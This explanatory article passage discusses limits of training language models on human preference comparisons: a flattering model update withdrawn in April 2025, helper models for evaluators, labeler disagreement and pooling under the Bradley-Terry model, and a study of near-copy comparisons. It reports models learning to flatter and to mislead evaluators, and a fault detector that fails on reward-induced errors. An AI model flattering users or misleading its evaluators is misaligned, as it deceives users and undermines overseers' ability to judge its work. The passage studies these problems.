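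In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its main chatbot models at the time, because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The company's checks before release evidently didn't prevent this. The withdrawal alone doesn't show that labelers' comparisons were the cause. Chandna and colleagues attribute misleading behaviour in commercial products to training on feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from training on paid annotators' judgements. The difference is plausible, since a user who asks whether a business plan is any good has a stake in the answer that a contractor reading the same exchange doesn't.

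### How well the helpers work

Wen and colleagues list several ways a language model can assist evaluators. It can split the task into parts, write test cases for a program, point out flaws in an answer, or argue against another model in front of a human judge. In principle, each would have helped their evaluators, who missed errors that a longer search would have found. But they observe that, with one exception from 2022, most research on such assistance has not checked whether it works on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

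As a safeguard, other researchers had trained a detector to identify faulty programs from a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such programs. When Wen's team applied a similar detector to their programming policy, it did little better than chance. A method that catches deliberately planted faults may therefore miss those that arise from a badly chosen reward.

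The helper also needs training, and if people reward it for pointing out flaws that sound serious, it may learn to invent them. Assistance can work only if the helper's output is easier to judge than the original answer. That is likely for a test case that anyone can run or a quotation that the reader can look up. It is less likely for an argument about which of two policies would be better for a country.

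### Pooling people who disagree

When a question is hard to judge, better evidence may not lead people to the same answer. People disagreed to some extent even about summaries. Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that two researchers agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed with each other. Discussion could therefore resolve much of the disagreement. One researcher may have overlooked a false detail, or the two may have settled on a common standard.

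The training data contain no such discussion. They usually contain one labeler's answer per pair, and the reward model learns from all the answers as if one slightly inconsistent person had given them. In 2020, four of seven labelers preferred the first of two summaries of the nervous bride's post. Suppose all labelers divide in that proportion. The data look the same whether everybody finds the first summary slightly better or four sevenths firmly prefer it and the rest firmly reject it, and in both cases the reward model gives the first summary a lead of $\ln(4/3) = 0.29$. By the same calculation as for flattery, the best possible policy then multiplies the odds of that kind of summary over the other by about 300, so it nearly always writes the kind that a narrow majority prefers.

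Pooling can also produce choices that no set of scores fits, even if every labeler is consistent. Suppose a third of the labelers rank three summaries A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley and Terry's model can't represent this cycle. Its best fit gives all three summaries the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. Collecting more labels would measure the two-to-one majorities more precisely but wouldn't correct the predictions.

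Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was better suited to summaries, where it is fairly clear what is good, than to goals on which people disagree. For such goals, they wrote, researchers should not use their own judgements as the standard, and the labelers should include members of the groups the model will affect. They did not choose their own labelers that way. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent Filipino. Recruiting more broadly would change whose majority decides, but giving each answer a single score would still rank one answer as best for everyone.

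### Choices between near-copies

The single score may also fail even when everybody agrees on what is good. When two options are almost the same, people compare them on the few details that differ, and may choose the better one more reliably than their scores would predict. Economists and psychologists have known of this effect since the 1960s. It could matter for reward models because many labeled pairs are two outputs of the same policy.

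Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a preprint by independent researchers, looked for the effect by adding a multiplier $k$ to Bradley and Terry's formula:

$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j).$$

The original formula has $k = 1$ for every pair. In 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, $k$ was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, relative to unrelated models. Each score in that analysis is a chatbot's average over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, so the researchers don't claim that the result applies to reward models.

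A separate test used the kind of data reward models are trained on: 177,467 comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, including those collected for evaluation. It gave each summary its own quality score and used comparisons between a human-written summary and a model's as the reference. For two summaries from the same policy, $k$ was 1.17, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.08 to 1.24. On its own, this suggests that labelers distinguished between such summaries more sharply than a single score per summary can explain.

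Further checks did not support that reading. The training comparisons alone gave 1.02 and the evaluation comparisons alone gave 1.08, and both intervals include 1. Both figures are below the 1.17 for the combined data, which may therefore come partly from differences between the two sets. The multiplier also fell as the two summaries became more similar in meaning, although the theory predicts a rise. With a more exact calculation, pairs from two unrelated families of models reached 1.15, almost the same as pairs from one policy. On simulated choices with a known answer, the method was off by up to about half the size of the effect. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

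If the figure of 1.17 were right, its direct effect on a reward model's predictions would be small. Where the usual formula gives the better of two summaries a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, the corrected formula would give it 76 per cent.
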